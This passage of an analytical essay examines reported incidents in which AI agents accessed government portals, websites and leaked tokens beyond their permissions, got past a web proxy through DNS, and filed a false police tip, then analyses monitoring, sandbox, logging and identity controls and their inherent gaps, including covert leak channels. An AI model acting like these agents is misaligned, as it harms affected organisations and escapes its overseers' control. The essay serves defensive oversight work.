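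So far, only Anthropic has explained how the first review missed an incident. METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents, initially for eight weeks, with access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, but it doesn't appear to have published its findings by early November. Two other METR documents about Anthropic could be mistaken for those findings. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's own risk report, and Anthropic had the right to veto its publication. METR's report of 5 November is about Anthropic's use of AI in research and is separate from the investigation of the hacking incidents, as The Indian Express confirms in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

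### Records that nobody reviewed in time

Even a thorough search of a complete log may uncover an incident too late for the people affected. OpenAI's agents got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, reportedly on 18 June. OpenAI is said to have discovered this in August and told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the access.

In a second Australian case, in June, agents accessed a New South Wales government website and non-public historical data on bushfires, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026), which relays reporting by the Guardian. OpenAI discovered the access on 29 September and informed the state after a 48-hour review.

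| Case | Event | Discovery | Notice to those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, early Opus 4.6 | January | August | By 9 September |
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | 18 June | August | 10 September |
| OpenAI, New South Wales website | June | 29 September | By 2 October |
| Anthropic, false police tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October |

The dates for the police tip come from Freedom Bunker's *Claude Calls The Cops* (2026), a hostile commentary that attributes them to Anthropic and the police.

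The delay before discovery and the delay before notice have different causes. In New South Wales, OpenAI took at least 91 days to find the access but only a few more to tell the government, so a faster search would have shortened the total delay most. In the Medicare case, OpenAI gave notice 10 to 40 days after discovery, depending on when in August it found the access, and better searching would not have shortened that delay.

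OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the company was slower than it wanted to be. In a post on X that Asianet Newsable quotes, he describes "gaining a clear understanding from petabytes of agent activity logs" while trying to be transparent. OpenAI has about 50 petabytes to review, and Bot Mutiny reports that the review costs more than $500,000 a day. Mint's *OpenAI Warns of Rogue AI Agents Targeting Over 100 Organisations* reports that OpenAI expects it to take months. Three months at that rate would cost at least $45 million.

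OpenAI is notifying organisations as it goes. It is starting with cases where its models may have bypassed security controls, made a service less available or otherwise harmed a website, according to a company statement reproduced in Zvi's *What Also Happened*. This order is sensible, but OpenAI can only prioritise cases it has already found. The amount of data explains why a search that began after July is slow, but not why so much was still unreviewed by then. Checking records as the agents produce them would spread out the work and find harm sooner.

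A company can also delete its logs before it discovers an incident. Anthropic found the January incident at least six months after it happened. A company that kept logs for only six months, the minimum that the EU's AI Act will set for high-risk systems, might have had no record of the incident left to search. The affected organisation may also have deleted its own logs by then.

### What a reviewer should report

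Raftari argues that a clean result is weak evidence unless the organisation can demonstrate that the transcripts are complete, that nobody has altered them, that the search is sensitive enough, and that someone independent has validated the result. A reviewer can put numbers on completeness and sensitivity by reporting four figures: how many runs existed (*N*), how many of them left a log (*L*), how many logs the review searched (*R*), and what share of planted test cases the search found (*q*). The chance that the review finds a given incident is then

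(*L*/*N*) × (*R*/*L*) × *q*

Suppose a company's agents completed 10,000 runs, of which 9,000 left a log. A review searched 7,200 of the logs and found 40 of 50 planted cases. The chance of finding any given incident is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 58%. A reviewer who finds three incidents should expect that there were about five. One who finds none can't conclude that none happened, because if there had been three, the chance of missing them all would still be about 8%. To interpret the statement "We searched 7,200 runs and found no incidents", a reader also needs to know the total number of runs and the share of planted cases the search found.

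This calculation assumes that incidents are equally common in the runs the review covered and the runs it missed. That may be wrong, because an agent that bypasses its harness may be more likely both to do harm and to leave no log. The reviewer should therefore also describe which runs are missing and why.

The number of runs has to come from outside the log, such as from the system that schedules the runs or the model provider's bill. Comparing those records with the list of searched transcripts reconciles whole runs, as was done earlier with database changes. This comparison might have exposed the set of runs that Anthropic's search missed. Runs by agents that nobody has found will still be missing unless the company estimates their number.

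Someone other than the searchers should write the planted cases, and they should include quiet incidents as well as obvious ones. Anthropic's experience with Mythos 5 suggests including cases in which the model explains away the harm in its reasoning. There should also be enough cases to support the detection rate being claimed. By the same calculation as for Anthropic's four incidents, a search that finds 20 out of 20 could have a true detection rate as low as 86%, and a claim of at least 95% requires finding 59 out of 59.

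Adding fake transcripts to the log tests only the search. A company can also test the logging by having an engineer perform a harmless forbidden action, such as connecting to a test address the company owns, during randomly chosen runs, and then counting how many of these actions appear in the review. An action counts as a miss if the software failed to log it or the review left it out.

The reviewer should also state when each event happened, when it was discovered and when those affected were notified, as well as how serious an event had to be to count as a finding. Without that threshold, a reader could easily have taken Anthropic's September result, "no other cases of similar or worse severity", to mean no other cases at all.

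## Whether the gaps are inherent

A company that measures its coverage and finds a gap still has to decide whether it can close it. There are three possible verdicts:

- A gap is inherent to any such control if every sandbox or log would have it, however well people built it and wherever they put it.
- A gap is inherent to placement if the same kind of control would close it from a different position.
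- A gap is contingent if better settings or more work would close it without moving the control.

Some gaps are not inherent. Claude Code runs commands unsandboxed by default when a package is missing, but an administrator can change that default. A sandbox around the whole agent would cover hooks that run outside a shell sandbox.

A gap is inherent if closing it would stop the agent from doing the work the company wants. Without this condition, no gap would count as inherent, because a company could close them all by switching its agents off. If closing a gap would only be expensive or inconvenient, it belongs under one of the other two verdicts. The verdict doesn't depend on the gap's size, so a contingent gap may expose a whole customer database while an inherent one leaks a few bits a day.

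### Agents that start somewhere else

The argument from placement has three premises:

1. A sandbox restricts only the processes that start inside it.
2. People can start other processes that have access to the same data.
3. One of those processes can be an agent.

If all three are true, no sandbox can guarantee that it encloses every agent.

Premise 1 is close to a definition, but a design used on phones might make it harmless. An iPhone starts every app in a sandbox, so its owner normally can't start an app outside one. A laptop could work the same way, but this would be harder because a coding agent has to work on the same files as the compiler, the editor and the test runner, while phone apps have little access to each other's files.

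Premise 2 fails on a locked-down machine. If a call-centre laptop can run only one approved application, nobody can start an unapproved agent on it. Locking down a developer's laptop disrupts work much more, because developers need to run new programs. Locking down a laptop also doesn't affect other devices. The call-centre worker can still photograph his screen and give the picture to an agent on his own phone, though he couldn't copy a million records that way.

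A company could also try to make premise 3 false by blocking connections to model providers, so that no other process could work as an agent. This is unreliable for the same reasons that network logs miss some agents. For example, an agent may use a model that runs on the laptop itself.

The argument shows that a boundary around one agent can't cover the agents beside it. A boundary around the whole machine or the data might cover them, so the gap is inherent to where the boundary is placed.

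### Channels that an agent needs

Moving the boundary doesn't help with harm that passes through it with permission. The argument from usefulness is that some of this harm is unavoidable:

1. An agent needs at least one channel out of its sandbox to do useful work.
2. A channel that can carry useful work can also carry harm.
3. The sandbox can't always distinguish the two.

The classic work on this problem is more optimistic than the argument. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who runs somebody else's program on private data and wants to stop it from passing the data to the program's owner. The program could save the data in a file for the owner to read later, send him a message, or encode the data in the bill, since he gets a copy. It could also vary its load on the computer while another program measures the slowdown and decodes the pattern.

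Lampson sorted the routes by which a program can leak data into storage, legitimate channels such as the bill for its use, and covert channels, which were never intended to carry information. He then looked for rules that would block them. Total isolation, in which a program keeps no memory of earlier runs and calls no other program, would be enough. He rejected it as impractical because even an innocent-looking request to the operating system can leak data.

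His replacement allows a confined program to call another program if that program is also confined, or if the customer trusts that program not to leak data or help others do so. OpenAI in effect trusted its package service this way, and the service forwarded agents' requests to the internet.

Lampson proposed "masking" for both legitimate and covert channels, which means the customer determines everything that goes into them. For a legitimate channel such as the bill, the customer can calculate the amount from published prices, and the vendor can refuse the job if he disagrees. For covert channels, the operating system has to hold the program to a pattern the customer has specified, if necessary by slowing it down or adding pointless disk reads.

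Lampson therefore thought that an operating system could confine any program, although the program might no longer work. He expected that controlling covert channels would take a lot of resources, and suggested limiting their capacity as a less demanding alternative. He also doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner concluded in a 1975 reply that a system could close storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency, but that closing covert channels seemed to reduce performance unreasonably.

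Masking works for some of an agent's channels. Suppose an agent may download any of 1,000 packages from a public registry, and an attacker can observe which ones it picks. Each choice can carry about 10 bits (log₂ 1,000), so 13 downloads are enough to leak a 128-bit encryption key. If the developer fixes the list and order of downloads in advance, the choices carry no information, though their timing still might. She can't do the same for an agent that writes emails, because she would have to decide the text of each email in advance, which is the work she wanted the agent to do.

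Besides leaking data, a program can harm its customer by not doing what its owner advertised. Lampson described both harms, and he saw no general technical solution to the second short of certifying the program. The billing library that an agent published too early is an example of the second, since no data leaked and the upload was a wrong result on a permitted channel. Lampson noted that wrong results at least leave the customer with evidence, whereas a leak usually leaves no sign.

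Each premise is open to a reasonable objection. Contrary to premise 1, an agent can do some work without a live channel. For example, a company could copy a project into a sealed virtual machine, let the agent repair a test there, and have an engineer read the changes before applying them. This reduces the channel to a single reviewed output, but she may still miss a subtle flaw.

As for premise 2, a channel can be so narrow that the harm is trivial. An agent that can only label each invoice "duplicate" or "not duplicate" can give wrong answers and leak one bit per answer, but it can't publish a package. Against premise 3, credentials limited to one task let a service refuse many harmful requests, though not those that look exactly like the task.

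The gap is smaller once these objections are considered, but it is inherent to any sandbox for an agent that does open-ended work. Its size depends heavily on design.

### Rules that a monitor can't enforce exactly

Even a gate on every channel can enforce only certain kinds of rule. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), worked out the limit for monitors that observe a program's steps and stop the program if its next step would break a rule. These include the reference monitor, firewalls and most of the enforcement in operating systems. Applied to agents, the argument runs:

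1. A monitor decides from the steps of one run so far.
2. It can respond to a violation only by stopping the run.
3. Some of the rules that companies need depend on more than this.

Schneider proved that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties. The term has a technical meaning here and needn't involve danger. Let σ be an execution, the sequence of steps in one run, and let *P*(σ) mean that σ obeys the rule. The rule is a safety property if, for every σ that breaks it,

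there is a step *i* such that *P*(σ[..*i*] τ) is false for every continuation τ

where σ[..*i*] is the first *i* steps of the run. Every run that breaks the rule therefore reaches a point after which nothing can repair it.

The proof derives three conditions on the rules a monitor can enforce. A monitor judges only one run, so the rule has to be one that each run obeys or breaks by itself. The monitor also has no information about future steps, and the program could end at any moment, so the monitor can't allow a violation on the chance that a later step will repair it. A monitor that rejects a run also has to do so after a finite number of steps. Any rule that meets all three conditions is a safety property.

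One of Schneider's examples of an enforceable rule is that a program may not send anything after it has read a file. The monitor needs only two states. It starts in "nothing read", switches to "file read" when the program first reads a file, and stops the program if it tries to send anything after that.

A rule that a customer who pays must eventually receive the service is not a safety property. The seller's program could always deliver in its next step, so no run reaches a point where the rule has been irreversibly broken. A monitor can prevent the program from doing anything else after the payment, but it can't make the program deliver, and stopping the program ensures that the customer never receives the service.

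Rules about information flow are unenforceable for a different reason. Suppose an agent that writes to customer A must reveal nothing about customer B's prices, but it signs off with "Kind regards" if B pays more than $100 and "Best regards" otherwise. Neither email contains anything improper. Detecting the leak requires comparing this run with a run in which B's price was different, and the monitor has only this one.

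#### Stricter rules and wider monitors

Premise 3 matters less if a company can replace an unenforceable rule with a stricter one. If the agent may not email anyone after opening B's records, it can't reveal B's prices to A. Schneider points out that monitors said to prevent information flow actually enforce a stronger rule that implies the intended one. But such a monitor also stops harmless runs, such as one that emails B its own prices.

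A monitor can also cover more than one agent, though premise 1 might suggest otherwise. Schneider allows the monitored program to be an entire system. In principle, a single monitor covering all of OpenAI's containers and the package service could have enforced a rule that no agent reads what another has posted. It would still have no information about runs that never happened. A company can test for the "Kind regards" leak by changing B's price and rerunning the agent many times, since a model's wording varies. That may reveal a leak, but it doesn't prevent one in a later email.

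#### Monitors that can alter actions

Premise 2 is the easiest to reject, because many monitors can do more than stop a program. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker's *Edit Automata* (2003) describes monitors that can also suppress individual actions, insert new ones, or do both. Their *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005) proves that monitors with both powers can enforce essentially every safety property that a stopping monitor can, along with some rules that aren't safety properties. Such a monitor holds actions back, lets the program continue as if they had taken effect, and releases them once the whole sequence obeys the rule.

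Suppose an agent moves $100 between two accounts by recording a debit and then a credit, and the rule is that debits must equal credits. The debit alone breaks the rule, so a monitor that can only stop the agent would have to block every debit, which would make transfers impossible. A monitor that can delay actions can hold the debit until the credit arrives and then release both. A harness could treat file edits the same way by keeping them in a temporary copy until the tests pass.

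A monitor can't pretend to perform an action and decide later whether to allow it if the action needs a response from outside. As Ligatti and colleagues explain, it can't pretend to send an email, wait for the reply, and then decide that the program shouldn't have sent it. It also can't insert an action that requires a secret key it doesn't have. Because it judges one run at a time, it can't enforce information-flow rules exactly.

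#### Safety properties that still go unenforced

Schneider's result is an upper limit, and there are some safety properties that a monitor can't enforce either. "The agent must answer every outage alert within 60 seconds" is a safety property, because a missed deadline can't be repaired. But a monitor can't enforce it, because stopping the agent doesn't keep the deadline from passing.

A more common difficulty is defining the steps. Schneider notes that enforcing "no sending after reading" requires identifying every way the program can send a message, including obscure ones deep inside the system. In September, OpenAI's web proxy blocked an agent's request, but the agent could still send messages through the DNS resolver. The rule was enforceable in theory but failed because the monitoring was incomplete, so the gap was contingent.

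The gap in enforcing rules about what must eventually happen is also mostly not inherent, since a company can use a monitor that holds actions back. The gap in controlling information flow is inherent to any control that works from a single run.

### Marks that identify an agent

All of this assumes that the company has found the agent it wants to monitor. An inventory of agents can never be provably complete if two premises hold:

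1. To prove that the inventory is complete, a company needs a test that separates every agent from other software.
2. No such test exists.

The evidence for premise 2 is Canale and Soulis's argument that an agent and a harmless script can behave identically on a laptop. Standards bodies haven't settled the matter. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a 2026 draft from the US standards institute NIST, Booth, Fisher and colleagues asked the public how AI agents differ from other software agents, how a company might identify them, and whether an agent's identity data should be fixed or change with each task.

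A company could try to create the missing test by registering its agents and giving each one a certificate. This would reliably identify the registered agents. But a program without a certificate could be an unregistered agent or an ordinary backup script, so certificates don't help count the unregistered agents.

The better objection is to premise 1. A company doesn't need a test for agents on a closed system, because it can list all the software. If a payment terminal can run only twelve approved programs, an engineer can examine all twelve, and any agent must be among them. A company with thousands of general-purpose laptops could do this only by locking them down.

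Companies rarely need proof for planning. An estimate that about 40 agents are missing, with a realistic margin of error, may be enough to decide whether to keep looking. But it doesn't justify telling a regulator or customer that every agent is under control.

The lack of proof is therefore inherent wherever people can run software the company hasn't examined. The number of missing agents isn't fixed, because more searching will usually find more of them.

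### Questions that come after the record

Logs have a limit of the same kind, because people choose what to record before they know what they will need to ask. Suppose a company learns in March that one version of a model misreads invoices in Swiss francs. It wants a list of the invoices that this version has handled since January, but its log doesn't include the model version. By Proposition 1, the log can't settle the question, however carefully anyone searches it. The general argument is:

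1. A log contains only the facts that somebody chose to record in advance.
2. Some questions arise later and need facts that nobody chose.

An engineer might answer premise 1 by proposing to save every input to an agent's virtual machine, including the model's replies. The company could then replay the run later and extract facts that nobody thought to log at the time. This would answer most questions about what happened inside the machine, but it would take a lot of storage and preserve every password and personal detail that the agent handled. It would also miss anything that happened outside the machine, such as a manager approving a payment by telephone.

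Premise 2 is less troubling if most questions are predictable. Investigators nearly always want to know who acted, when, on what, and with whose authority, so a company can choose log fields for these questions in advance.

The company could easily have logged the model version, so that gap was avoidable. It could also have logged the facts needed to answer any other particular question. But no practical log can record enough to answer every question, so the risk of missing a useful fact is inherent to any log.

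### Moving control to the resource

The main reply to these arguments is that companies should control access at their databases and services rather than try to sandbox every agent. These systems could admit only registered agents, each with its own short-lived credential, so an agent that nobody had found or sandboxed would get little access.

In a typical design, a registered agent starts a task by proving its identity to an identity service. The service gives it a token that lists the agent, the person it acts for and the actions it may take. The token expires after a set time, such as ten minutes. The agent sends the token with each request to the database, which checks it and records the names of the agent and the person. The database refuses any request without a valid token.

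The database can apply this check to every request, wherever the agent runs. At the hypothetical company with 400 agents, only 54% of actions pass through an enforcement point in a sandbox. If the billing database checked tokens, it would check 100% of the requests it receives, including those from the 40 agents missing from the inventory. That figure covers only requests to one database, not all actions, but at many companies the most important requests go to a handful of such systems.

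#### Who argues for it

NIST's February draft proposes a project to apply existing identity standards to agents inside organisations. Booth and colleagues want access systems to distinguish agents from people and base decisions on the agent's identity. They also want to link each agent to the user who delegated authority to it, and each logged action to the agent that took it.

Most of the standards under consideration already exist. OAuth handles tokens, and OpenID Connect, which is built on OAuth, handles logins. SPIFFE issues cryptographic identities to running programs. SCIM creates and removes accounts across systems, which could help with agents that nobody has properly retired.

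The project has moved slowly. Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026), the notice for a conference session on 10 November, says the draft drew over 600 formal responses and still describes the demonstration project as planned. *Back to the Future*, an August NIST post based on those responses, describes many of the difficulties as the same ones that have plagued identity management for decades. NIST continued the series in October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*.

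These problems are old, which suggests that much of the gap is not inherent. For example, many of OpenAI's runs shared an Artifactory credential, which is a familiar kind of mistake with a known fix.

Companies that sell identity products predictably agree. Entrust's *Agentic AI Reference Architecture* calls for a unique identity for every agent, tied to a human owner and enforced through short-lived, revocable credentials. Guidance from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and its partner agencies similarly recommends treating each agent as a distinct identity with tightly limited privileges, according to Enterprise Security Tech.

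#### What an unknown agent could still do

The claim that an unknown agent gains little depends on two premises of its own:

1. The valuable data is behind services that check agents' credentials.
2. An unregistered agent can't get a credential that works.

Local files are the main exception to premise 1. A developer's laptop may contain a copy of the code, and a sales manager may have downloaded the customer list. Any agent they start can read these files without contacting a database. Remote workspaces reduce the number of local copies, but people still need to download some files.

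Premise 1 also requires every important service to support detailed checks, and many don't yet. In its response to NIST, the OpenID Foundation (2026) describes a mismatch between the fine-grained results people and agents expect from identity systems and what organisations have implemented. More work can close this part of the gap.

Borrowed user credentials are a harder problem for premise 2. The database has to admit people as well as agents, so an unregistered agent can enter as a person. Persona (2026), which sells identity verification, warns that an agent can satisfy all three classic login factors (something the user knows, something she has and something she is) through legitimate delegation. For example, she might type her password, confirm the login on her phone with her fingerprint, and let the agent continue in the open session.

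A company can restrict this by accepting logins only from devices it manages, where security software may be able to identify the program behind a request. But this puts part of the control back on the laptop, and the company again has to match the laptop's records with the database's.

Short-lived credentials limit how much an agent can do with a stolen credential. If a token lasts ten minutes and an agent copies it at a random moment, the token will have five minutes left on average. At one request per second, that allows 300 requests, which is serious but far less than a year's access would allow. A token published by accident last month would already have expired. The leaked Hugging Face tokens that OpenAI's agents found in May would probably not have worked if Hugging Face had made them expire within minutes.

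#### What a registered agent could still do

Registering an agent doesn't prevent it from misusing the access it was granted. The agent that wrongly cancelled a customer's invoice may have had its own identity, a fresh token and permission to cancel invoices. The guidance that Enterprise Security Tech covers includes scenarios in which compromised agents with excessive permissions approve payments or modify contracts while appearing legitimate in the audit logs.

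Narrower permissions would help, but somebody has to choose them before the agent starts. Booth and colleagues ask how to do this when an agent's required actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". They also ask how to decide whether a user may read an answer that an agent has assembled from several sources. The agent might be correctly granted access to each source, but the combined answer could still reveal something the user shouldn't have. This is again a problem of information flow, because a database that checks one request at a time has no record of what the agent read elsewhere.

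NIST's initial project also excludes external agents from untrusted sources, so it would not address Hugging Face's situation when another company's agents arrived with its users' credentials.

Control at the resource is still the best way to handle unsandboxed agents, as long as the data is in a service and not on a laptop. It also improves attribution. It does much less to prevent harm through permitted channels, because the database allows those requests for the same reason the sandbox did.

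### Verdicts

| Gap | Verdict | What closes or narrows it | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands run without a sandbox when it can't start | Contingent | A setting that makes the agent exit | Users who can change the setting |
| Hooks and local MCP servers run outside a shell sandbox | Inherent to placement | A sandbox around the whole agent | Remote MCP servers |
| Someone starts an agent outside the sandbox | Inherent to placement | Locked-down machines, or credential checks at the resource | Local files and personal devices |
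| An unregistered agent uses a person's login | Inherent to placement at the resource | Logins only from managed devices that can identify the program | Programs that the device can't identify |
| Harm through a channel the task needs | Inherent to any sandbox around open-ended work | Narrower channels, one-task credentials, review of results | Harmful requests that look like the task |
| An unlisted way to send data | Contingent for each route | Testing every service the agent can reach | Routes that nobody has identified |
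| Rules about what must eventually happen | Mostly contingent | A monitor that holds actions back | Emails and other actions that need an outside response |
| Rules about information flow | Inherent to any monitor of single runs | A stricter rule that implies the one wanted | Harmless runs that the stricter rule blocks |
| No proof that the inventory is complete | Inherent where people can run unexamined software | A closed system with a full software list | Agents on computers outside that system |
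| A log lacks a particular field | Contingent | Writing the rules before choosing the fields | Questions that nobody expected, which is inherent to any log |
| A log doesn't separate the agent from its user | Contingent | A separate identity for each agent | Outside services that record only the user |
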